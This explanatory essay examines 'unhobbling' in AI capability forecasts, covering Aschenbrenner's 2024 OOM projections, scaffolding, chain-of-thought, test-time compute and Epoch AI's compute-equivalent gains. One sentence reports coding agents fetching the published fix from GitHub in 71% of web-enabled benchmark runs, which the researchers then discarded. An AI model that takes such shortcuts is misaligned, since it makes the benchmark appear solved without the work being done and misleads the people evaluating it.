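# Unhobbling as a category of AI progress in capability forecasts

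## What a capability forecast counts, and what it can leave out

Unhobbling is progress in artificial intelligence that comes from removing limits on how a trained model can apply its abilities. It is counted separately from the gains of training a larger model or training it more efficiently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named the category in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a forecast of AI progress through 2027. The chatbots of that year had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and mostly wrote their answers without working anything out first. Aschenbrenner thought these limits held the models back much as a hobble, which ties a horse's legs, keeps it from wandering away. He expected that removing these limits would produce "drop-in remote workers", AI agents that can take over a remote job without the employer reorganizing the work.

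A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Most start from things people can count, like chips and money, so unhobbling is hard to include. Aschenbrenner called it the hardest of his categories to quantify. Forecasters may predict too little progress if they leave unhobbling out, and will predict too much if they add it to figures that already include it.

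### How a model comes to fix a bug

Developers keep a program's code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every change. Suppose a user of a large security scanner complains that it lists an application as "Sample.app" instead of "Sample". An AI system receives the complaint and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. Researchers then run tests that the system cannot see to check whether the patch works. They combine hundreds of tasks like this into benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. This example is loosely adapted from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark has 642 tasks. The best system tested solved 99.4% of them.

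Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has learned from a great deal of code, quite possibly including bugs of this sort and their fixes, but it only continues whatever text it receives. Given the complaint about "Sample.app", it may well write a second complaint or a reply from the scanner's maintainer.

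Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, where a computer can check the result, outputs that are correct. After this, the model treats the complaint as a request and proposes an edit. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It might consider two places in the code where the name could come from and rule one out before writing the patch.

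The model still cannot open a file without scaffolding, the software around it that gives it tools, stores its notes and calls it repeatedly. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, call this software a harness. The simplest one they tested, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line. The model writes a command that searches the repository for ".app". The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Then the model reads a file, changes a line, runs the program, gets an error and tries again.

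All this makes the conversation longer, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3, from 2020, had room for about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for more than a million. Big repositories can exceed even that, so an agent has to search for the relevant files. The scaffold determines what happens when the window fills up. A run in mini-SWE-agent stops, while Claude Code and OpenCode, the two fuller products in Liu and Han's comparison, condense the earlier conversation and continue.

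Every step also uses inference compute, or test-time compute, which is the computation needed to run a model rather than train it. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every bug, and the same model costs far more to run on a bug if it spends an hour reading and testing than if it answers at once.

### From inputs to abilities

Forecasters usually find a result that has moved steadily with the inputs to training and extend the trend, rather than asking whether a future model will fix a particular bug. The chief input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The result may be a benchmark score or pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. The forecaster plots past models' results against their compute, estimates how much compute developers will buy over the next few years, and reads the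 expected result off the extended line. The last and loosest step is deciding which practical abilities go with that result.

Compute grows so fast that people count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train in 2019 and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ a year later. That is about 75 times as many, or a little under two OOMs. Half an OOM is a factor of about three, because multiplying by it twice has to give ten.

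Developers also get more out of each operation through algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute they need to reach a given level of performance. It improves with better training methods and, despite its name, with better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), pictures an improvement as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute, since each level of capability now takes less compute. The shift also means that a developer using the same compute gets a more capable model. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency.

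Say a laboratory trains its next model with 10 times the compute of the last one, using methods that need a third as much compute for the same result. Then:

10 (physical compute) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 30 (effective compute)

The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the laboratory's old methods on 30 times the compute. Much of the appeal of OOMs is that they turn this multiplication into addition, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Adding them this way assumes that the efficiency gain is equally large at every scale of training, which Ho calls oversimplified. The pace of the gains is also very uncertain. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and researchers dispute what the existing estimates already include.

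Trend lines can also bend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5. The models' log-perplexity, a standard measure of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line would have missed this change, but the error would at least concern something the forecast tracks. A forecaster could also predict the loss exactly and still be wrong about what the finished systems can do.

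### Equal on paper

Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, and later stages of development don't change it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Similar loss doesn't prove that the two models share a base model, but a forecaster who knew only the loss would have judged them about equally capable.

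OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he lists its failure to account for advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. That omission is larger than it used to be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

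Scaffolding can raise a model's benchmark score without any further training. Aschenbrenner reported that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, an older benchmark of repository bugs, and 14 to 23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early coding agent. The difference is smaller but still large for a later model, GPT-4o, which the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists at 23.2% in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. For this reason, *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems, each with the model as only one component.

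More recent evidence makes scaffolds look less important. Liu and Han put seven models through three of them and then, as a control, ran many of the same combinations again with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did merely repeating the run. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds on one model were within five points. (There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.)

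This result weakens the case for selling scaffolds on their scores. It is weaker evidence against unhobbling than it looks, because even mini-SWE-agent lets the model search the code, run it and read the errors. The experiment did not test a model writing patches without these tools. The first set of tools may well improve results a great deal, with each later refinement adding rather little.

Researchers use the term post-training enhancement for any technique that improves a model after its initial training at a small fraction of the training cost. The label is slightly misleading because it covers scaffolds and prompts, which involve no training, as well as cheap further training. Some researchers have tried to convert these gains into the amount of training compute that would produce the same improvement, so that they can compare them with other sources of progress on the same scale.

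### Three things a handicap can be

The term "unhobbling" compares an AI model to an able horse held back by a strap. The comparison fits some limits on AI models well and others hardly at all.

The easiest case is a model that lacks a resource outside itself, such as a calculator, a file or permission to act. A model that has the complaint about "Sample.app" but no access to the repository cannot identify which file to change, however capable it is. Giving it access removes that obstacle without changing the model.

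A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show in ordinary use. Aschenbrenner's main example is mathematics. For some time, people had language models answer hard problems immediately, and the models did poorly. The same models did much better when users prompted them to write out their steps. Similarly, a coding model might get a patch wrong when the user simply requests it, but get it right if the user first asks it to trace where the application's name comes from.

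Unhobbling can also mean supplying a missing skill, an ability that the model does not have until further training creates it. For example, an agent with every tool it needs might make a wrong edit, see the tests fail, and make the same edit again until the budget runs out. More access will not help it. In a footnote on long projects, Aschenbrenner notes that the internet holds very little text recording a whole month of reasoning, mistakes included. A model would therefore have had few chances to learn how to recover from errors, and he says that unlocking the ability "will require a new kind of training". Yet he counts it as unhobbling because he thinks the model has most of the raw capability and needs only a few extra skills. Whether that label fits depends largely on how few. If developers have to build the ability by training, the gain starts to look like ordinary training progress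 under another name. Sorting the later cases by these three meanings is a way to find out how often the model already had the ability.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish latent abilities from missing skills. One can test for a missing resource by supplying it without changing the model, and for a latent ability by changing the prompt. But when an improvement takes further training, one can't tell from the better score whether the training uncovered an ability or created it. Even the people in charge of the research describe it differently. Pachocki wrote that the various other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Twelve days later, Kaplan wrote that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Neither was writing about hobbles, and a choice of verb is weak evidence, but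 their descriptions differ on roughly the question that researchers need evidence to settle.

### What to ask of a claimed gain

Measuring a gain from unhobbling requires a benchmark and a baseline, since a jump from 2% to 14% and a jump from 93% to 95% can both be attributed to better scaffolding. It also requires checking what the new resource helped the model do. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, and Liu and Han discarded those runs.

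When several changes arrive together, it is hard to say how much unhobbling, or any other change, contributed to progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up that coincided, within the same few months, with more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and the arrival of models that write out their reasoning. One of its four measures, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. A forecast may also count the gain from a new technique twice if its estimate of algorithmic efficiency rests on the scores of models that already benefited from that technique.

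A forecaster who turns a single large gain from unhobbling into a yearly rate needs some reason to expect more such gains. Developers can give a model access to a repository only once, but they can lengthen its context window many times, though each extension may help less than the one before.

How soon a limit can be removed depends on how artificial it is, which differs across the three meanings. If the model lacks a resource, developers can often supply it about as fast as they can write the software and persuade somebody to grant the permissions. If the ability is latent, the model may need only a better prompt, once somebody finds it. If the skill is missing, the model has to be trained, which may be expensive and may not work.

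## The 2024 forecast that named the category

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. In the first, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, which is his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The later essays cover what he expects to follow, including superintelligence, so much of the series depends on that date. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for the law and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) noted that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis.

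The idea of unhobbling is older than the name. In 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out, *Are we in an AI overhang?* defined an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realized it is possible. The unused resource there was mostly money. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute, and Google, Amazon or Microsoft could easily have paid for something 100 times larger. That is a reason to expect bigger models, rather than better use of the existing ones. (A passing remark that GPT-3's way of encoding text "cripples it on many tasks" comes closer to a hobble.)

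By March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was applying the word "overhang" to the models themselves. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Clark wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew at release how much it could do. The same year, in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, Cotra and Piper attributed the fast progress of language models to scaling them up and to "schlep", the tedious work of making usable systems out of them. Aschenbrenner's scheme is nearly the same, but he splits scaling into compute and algorithmic efficiency, and calls most of the schlep unhobbling.

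### The two trends he adds up

Aschenbrenner calls his method "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. The training compute of leading AI systems had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half, mainly because developers spent more on it. It grew faster between GPT-2 and GPT-4, by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 in four years. He thought another 2 OOMs were very likely by the end of 2027, on a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and 3 OOMs were plausible, on one costing over $100 billion.

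He also puts algorithmic efficiency at about 0.5 OOMs a year. The best data come from image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods and the trend held from 2012 to 2021. Estimates for language models were similar but less certain. He counts 1 to 2 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, partly because GPT-3 was little more than a scaled-up GPT-2. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4 cost about as much to use at release as GPT-3 had, although it was far better.

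His estimates, in OOMs, come to this:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling | no number: "from base model to chatbot" | no number: from chatbot to agent or drop-in remote worker |

The best guess of 5 OOMs in four years is higher than the trends imply. Compute and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, would together add 4. If algorithmic efficiency adds 2, reaching 5 requires 3 OOMs of compute, which he calls plausible, rather than the 2 he calls very likely. That would raise the total from 10,000 to 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. At 100,000 times, a laboratory that needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute,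 if it could spread the work perfectly across its chips.

To translate orders of magnitude into abilities, he compares the models to children. GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, so a second jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert with a PhD. He admits the comparison is flawed and the error bars are large. Developers might also run out of good text to train on, though he expects them to find a way around this.

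### A third driver without a number

Aschenbrenner treats unhobbling as a kind of algorithmic progress. He counts a new method as algorithmic efficiency if it produces a better base model for the same compute, and as unhobbling if it expands what people can do with a base model.

Early in the chapter, he proposes to trace all three drivers in units of effective compute, but he never does this for unhobbling. His main graph covers only base models, according to its caption, and the 5 OOMs also exclude unhobbling. Later he concedes that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others, but judges them at least roughly similar in size. He relies on an Epoch AI survey that found gains worth 5 to 30 times the training compute on many benchmarks, and on tests by the evaluation group METR, in which GPT-4's score rose from 5% to nearly 40% without a new base model.

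"Roughly similar magnitude" is very loose because the other two drivers are so far apart. By his figures for 2019 to 2023, it could mean anything from 1 OOM, the low end for algorithms, to 4, the high end for compute. Adding that would change the total for those years from 4.5–6 OOMs to 5.5–10. I doubt anybody could forecast much with such a range, so he was probably right to leave it out of the sum.

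But his conclusion also depends on unhobbling, which he left out of the 5 OOMs. He expects the 5 OOMs to make the models more intelligent, and unhobbling to turn them from chatbots into coworkers. He says that if unhobbling doesn't go as far as he expects, we may be stuck with expert chatbots. He also thought that a remote worker would need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4, "possibly not even that much better". So checking only the effective compute would miss the more important half of his prediction about remote workers.

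### What he counted as past unhobbling

Aschenbrenner lists six past improvements and gives a multiple for two of them. Raters liked a small model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as much as one over 100 times larger without it. Chain-of-thought prompting could be worth more than 10 times the effective compute on math and reasoning problems. These multiples aren't comparable, because the first is a ratio of model sizes based on which answers people prefer, and the second is a ratio of compute on problems that mostly have a right answer.

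He gives test scores for scaffolding and for later post-training. Besides the Devin result, he reports that GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI's continued post-training raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72% on MATH, which consists of high school competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, which consists of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 also gained nearly 100 points on a leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time.

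The last two are tools and context length. ChatGPT could by then browse the web and run some code, but he gives no estimate of how much this helped. He argues that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant context can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000, and calls this "effectively a large compute efficiency gain".

The boundary between unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency is unclear. Developers generally have to train a model to handle a longer context, and post-training is itself training, so neither simply unlocks a finished model. A forecaster could reasonably count longer context as algorithmic efficiency. Aschenbrenner discusses reinforcement learning under algorithmic efficiency, as a way to get more out of limited data, and also under unhobbling, where he suggests that "a small amount" of it might teach models to plan and to correct their errors. His scheme therefore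 would not settle where to count a new reinforcement learning method.

### Three steps to a remote worker

Besides the lack of memory, computer use and thinking before answering, Aschenbrenner names two other handicaps. Models could mostly hold only short exchanges, whereas a useful colleague might spend a week on a problem and return with a report. The models also knew nothing about the particular user or company. He expects three steps to deal with all five handicaps.

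He called the first the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes into the job, who has not yet read the company's documents, messages or code. New employees aren't much use until they have been there a while. He thought a very long context window might be enough to onboard a model, by letting it read all this material.

He considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. Models that can process images as well as text would join video calls, send email and use ordinary software as an employee does. He expected developers to enable all of this "in one fell swoop" instead of adding tools one by one.

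The remaining step is to let models think for longer. He says GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently when working through a problem. He assumes, without giving a source, that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour working week of thought is 240,000 tokens, and a few million tokens amount to months. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions increases inference compute by four orders of magnitude. He calls the unused potential a "test-time compute overhang".

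### From a board game to language models

To estimate what those 4 OOMs might be worth, Aschenbrenner turns to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021) trained programs to play it using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests promising moves, and a search explores what could follow. Developers can make such a program stronger by training the network longer or letting the program search more positions before each move.

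Jones was mainly interested in whether results on small boards predict results on larger ones. But he also found a steady exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. On a 9×9 board, 10 times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much test-time compute. A factor of 15 is about 1.2 OOMs, so for Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs:

4 (inference compute) ÷ 1.2 = 3.3 (training compute)

Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3 OOMs and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is 2.5 to 4 OOMs of effective compute by his other numbers. Adding it to his best guess for 2027 would raise the total from 5 OOMs to 8. He doesn't add it, and says only that the gain might be this large if a similar relationship held for language models.

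It is very uncertain whether Jones's Hex result carries over to language models. His searches ranged from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 OOMs, so an increase of 4 OOMs would be about 20 times larger than the largest he tested. Even within his range, the gains level off as the programs approach perfect play. A Hex program also has the exact rules, so it can compute the position after any series of moves, and every game ends in a clear win or loss. A language model that spends a month on a marketing plan has no such simulator, and it may take a year to see whether the plan was good.

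The conversion also assumes that a model can make use of the extra compute, which is what unhobbling is supposed to achieve. A Hex program can do so just by searching for longer. GPT-4 could not do the equivalent, since it tended to go off the rails or get stuck after a while. The 3 OOMs are therefore an estimate of the gain if developers teach models to think for months, not of how likely they are to succeed.

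Researchers have since tried to estimate the exchange rate between inference and training compute in language models. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed several techniques for trading one for the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their conclusion that the techniques and domains vary too much for a precise general figure. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save around 1 OOM. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) still offers a formula, in which each OOM of inference compute is worth 0.7 OOMs of pretraining. Four OOMs of inference would then be worth 2.8 OOMs of pretraining, very close to Aschenbrenner's number. The essay draws on Jones as well as on Villalobos and Atkinson, so the match is not independent confirmation.

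Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rate against published benchmark results. To score 70% on the hardest part of GPQA, the best models in one band of training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens, while those with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. He reports the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio of his two figures is about 14, which is 1.2 OOMs and almost exactly what Jones found in Hex. He counts tokens, and a smaller model usually needs less compute per token, so the rate measured in compute may be even better. I find it surprising that a ratio from a board game matches the GPQA results so closely.

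Ruiloba Portilla's data support replacing about 1 OOM of training compute with extra thinking, but they don't show that extra thinking can replace 3. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. Forethought, however, cites a set of puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without reaching a plateau. That is the full 4 OOMs, but the comparison is between two different models, so some of the improvement may come from o3's training.

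The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with 9 times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, another benchmark, the smaller model gained more per token. Forethought expects longer thinking to help most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in much of math and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Aschenbrenner's remote worker would do long tasks, but in many office jobs a computer can't check the answers.

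One of Ruiloba Portilla's findings does favor Aschenbrenner. On most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores leveled off, which suggests that developers are teaching models to think for longer, as he predicted. But the newer models often differ in other ways too, so this finding cannot show how much GPT-4 would have improved with only more time to think.

### Disputes over the units

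Critics of the series objected that its orders of magnitude (OOMs) had no clear unit. An OOM sometimes means a factor of ten in arithmetic operations, sometimes a factor of ten in effective compute, and sometimes, it seems, ability itself. Defenders replied that each driver, even unhobbling, can be defined in terms of training compute by asking how many more operations would have given the same improvement. They granted that this is hand-wavy, but said that a gain can be real and still hard to measure.

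I think the defenders are right about the definitions. The critics made a better point about growth, that chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolding can improve a model without multiplying its abilities year after year. This doesn't undermine the 5 OOMs, because Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of them and grants in an addendum that unhobblings are "likely finite". It does matter for his forecast of a remote worker, because he expects large further gains from unhobbling there and has no trend line for them.

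The graphs drew similar complaints. The right-hand side of the main one plots Aschenbrenner's projections, and nobody has measured a scale that runs from preschooler to PhD. He does label the figures as rough estimates. The way the scale combines with unhobbling bothers me more. He calls GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and when it fails at something a high schooler can do, he mostly blames the hobbles, so it is hard to see what failure would count against the comparison. GPT-4 did earn the exam scores behind the label despite its hobbles. But exams test a small part of what high schoolers can do, and for the rest, his explanation is testable only if he names the hobble and somebody removes it.

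Kannegieter doubts that removing hobbles would be enough. He argues that giving a model tools does not teach it which one to use, when to use it or which results to trust. Chain-of-thought prompting has the same weakness, he says, because the model still has to pick the right intermediate questions and answer each one correctly. He also worries that an automated researcher would soon become useless if it built on its own hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. By his count, the 165-page series uses the word "hallucination" only once.

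In the terms used earlier, he is saying that Aschenbrenner mistook missing skills for missing resources. This seems right about judgment but wrong about some of his own examples. He notes that GPT-4 never got more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. A calculator fixes that, and knowing when to use one doesn't take much judgment. He also cites ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model had scored 43% by July 2024, against 84% for people. That gap closed within months, when o3 scored between 76% and 88%, depending on the version, in the results that Forethought reproduces. The earlier models' low scores on those puzzles were therefore not due to a permanent limit of language models.

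Kannegieter's last complaint is that Aschenbrenner argues for unhobbling in the future conditional, with phrases like "it actually seems possible that". That phrase comes from a passage about training data, but the unhobbling section is worded the same way. Aschenbrenner writes that developing longer thinking "might merely be a matter of" small algorithmic wins, and that "perhaps" a little reinforcement learning would be enough. Longer thinking is the only one of the three steps to a remote worker for which he gives a measured exchange rate, in this case between test-time and training compute, and that rate comes from the board game Hex.

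## Expressing tools and prompts as training compute

To estimate the value of tools, prompts and scaffolds, Aschenbrenner relied largely on *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 Epoch AI survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. They collected published results for about fourteen techniques, without running new experiments, and estimated how much more training would have improved each model by the same amount. Their survey is the main evidence that improving a finished model can add as much capability as training a much larger one.

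The survey sorts post-training enhancements into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved problems. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's work and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one, by majority vote or with a second model that grades them. Data enhancements produce better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset.

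These types cover more than unhobbling, because better data can teach the model something new, which is hard to describe as removing a handicap. To make Minerva, for example, researchers trained Google's PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, using about 10% as much compute as the original training.

### From a test score to a multiple of compute

Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement in a test score into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. This puts gains on different tests on one scale, since ten more points on a math test may be a very different achievement from ten more on a trivia quiz. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits them with introducing the measure. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied it to OpenAI's o1.

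Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, in factors of ten, and a benchmark score up the side. Ordinary models lie on a rising curve. A new technique lifts one of them straight up off the curve, because its score improves and its training compute stays the same. The CEG is the distance from there across to the right, back to the curve. (This is the same horizontal distance that Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses to picture algorithmic efficiency.) In four steps:

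1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, meaning that they split compute between a larger model and more text for the best result. Applying it also requires a curve of performance against training compute, and few papers test enough models to draw one. So Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is then a lower bound on the technique's gain, since the larger model would need even more compute to catch up.

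### A calculator for a small model

*Toolformer* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a calendar. The resulting model is also called Toolformer. Its fine-tuning data was web text with tool calls inserted, keeping only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict.

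On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, GPT-J solved 5.2%, Toolformer 29.4% and GPT-3 10.0%. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³. The fine-tuning added only about 10¹⁹, less than a thousandth of the total, so:

3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21

Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain above 20 for arithmetic, filling in facts and answering questions about dates. On general question answering, GPT-3 beat Toolformer, by 65.9 to 48.8 on one of three tests, so the lower bound there is 7, based on a comparison with OPT, a smaller model. The translator helped in every language tested, but Toolformer still did not consistently beat GPT-J, mainly because fine-tuning had made it worse in some languages.

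The developers also tested Toolformer with its tools switched off. On SVAMP it dropped to 6.3%, so nearly all the gain came from the calculator. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, it still got 14.8%, twice GPT-J's score and slightly better than GPT-3's. The developers suspect that training on so many worked calculations had improved the model's own arithmetic. When they repeated the procedure on smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters mostly gained nothing from having tools, since a calculator helps only a model that can already work out what to type into it.

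### Eight solved problems

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt. Their standard prompt usually gave a model eight example problems with answers, followed by a new problem. For chain-of-thought prompting, they added the intermediate steps to the same examples, and the model then wrote out its own steps.

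They tried this on three sizes of PaLM. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the version with 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. The version with 540 billion scored only 17.9% without the steps. Google had trained both on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differs by the same factor as their size:

540 billion ÷ 62 billion ≈ 9

The gain is at least that large, and it was also at least 9 on a second math set and on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible. But with the steps, the 62-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on SVAMP, falling from 48.2% to 46.7%, and the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly worse on GSM8K.

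Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots before answering, to test whether the extra computation was enough by itself. It didn't help, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer. So the content of the steps mattered, and since no training took place, the larger models must already have been able to produce them. This is one of the clearest cases of latent ability in the survey. The smallest models responded to the prompt with fluent but illogical steps, which suggests that they lacked the skill.

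### The other estimates and what they cost

Most of the survey's estimates are above 5, and some are above 20. They vary widely between techniques, and even more between tests of the same technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; about 1 on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
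| WebGPT (web browser) | over 13 on questions needing long answers | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval from a text database | 43 on one dataset; almost none on two others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 |
| LATS (agent scaffold) | over 10 on short programming problems | none | 80 |
| Verification (grading 100 answers) | over 26 on math problems | 0.05% | 200 |
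| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after fine-tuning on human demonstrations and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning raised human raters' preference for the model by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and reinforcement learning then raised it by more than a 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two factors gives 3,900. Davidson and colleagues call this overly optimistic because the training aimed specifically at raters' approval. The models compared also differed in size by a factor of only about 130, so the 3,900 figure extrapolates well beyond the range tested.

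The WebGPT figure of 13 measures the benefit of more training in using a browser, although its row suggests the benefit of having one. WebGPT fine-tuned GPT-3 on records of people using a browser. It compared models that all had the browser, and found that eight times as many records helped more than growing the model about 13-fold, from 13 to 175 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and often less than 0.1%, according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper. These figures leave out labor. One method of training a grading model needed people to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

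Some techniques take no extra compute to run, but others reduce training compute by using more for every answer. In the verification result, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions and a grader picked one, and together they beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Compute per answer is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the large model uses about 29 times as much as the small one. Writing and grading the 100 solutions uses 200 times as much as a single answer from the small model, or about seven times as much as an answer from the large model. With chain of thought, a model one-ninth the size writes up to ten times as much text, so it uses roughly as much compute per answer as the larger model. Whether these techniques save compute overall depends on how many answers people want.

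### Choosing what to beat

Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique's inventors may choose tests that favor it, and may be more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when their technique wins. *Toolformer* reports choosing tasks for which at least one of its tools was assumed to be useful. The survey then keeps the highest gain it finds on each benchmark, unless there is a specific reason to reject the comparison.

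Toolformer's "over 20" depends on the baseline as well as the test. It holds only for models prompted without solved examples, which are another of the survey's enhancements. *Toolformer* tested every model without them, and GPT-3 got 10.0% on SVAMP. With Wei and colleagues' ordinary prompts, which included solved examples, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM got 48.2% without tools or written-out steps. That PaLM took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations to train, slightly less than GPT-3. A plain model with GPT-3's compute and a few examples in its prompt can therefore beat Toolformer easily. Toolformer might have improved with examples too, so it was fair to compare the models without them.

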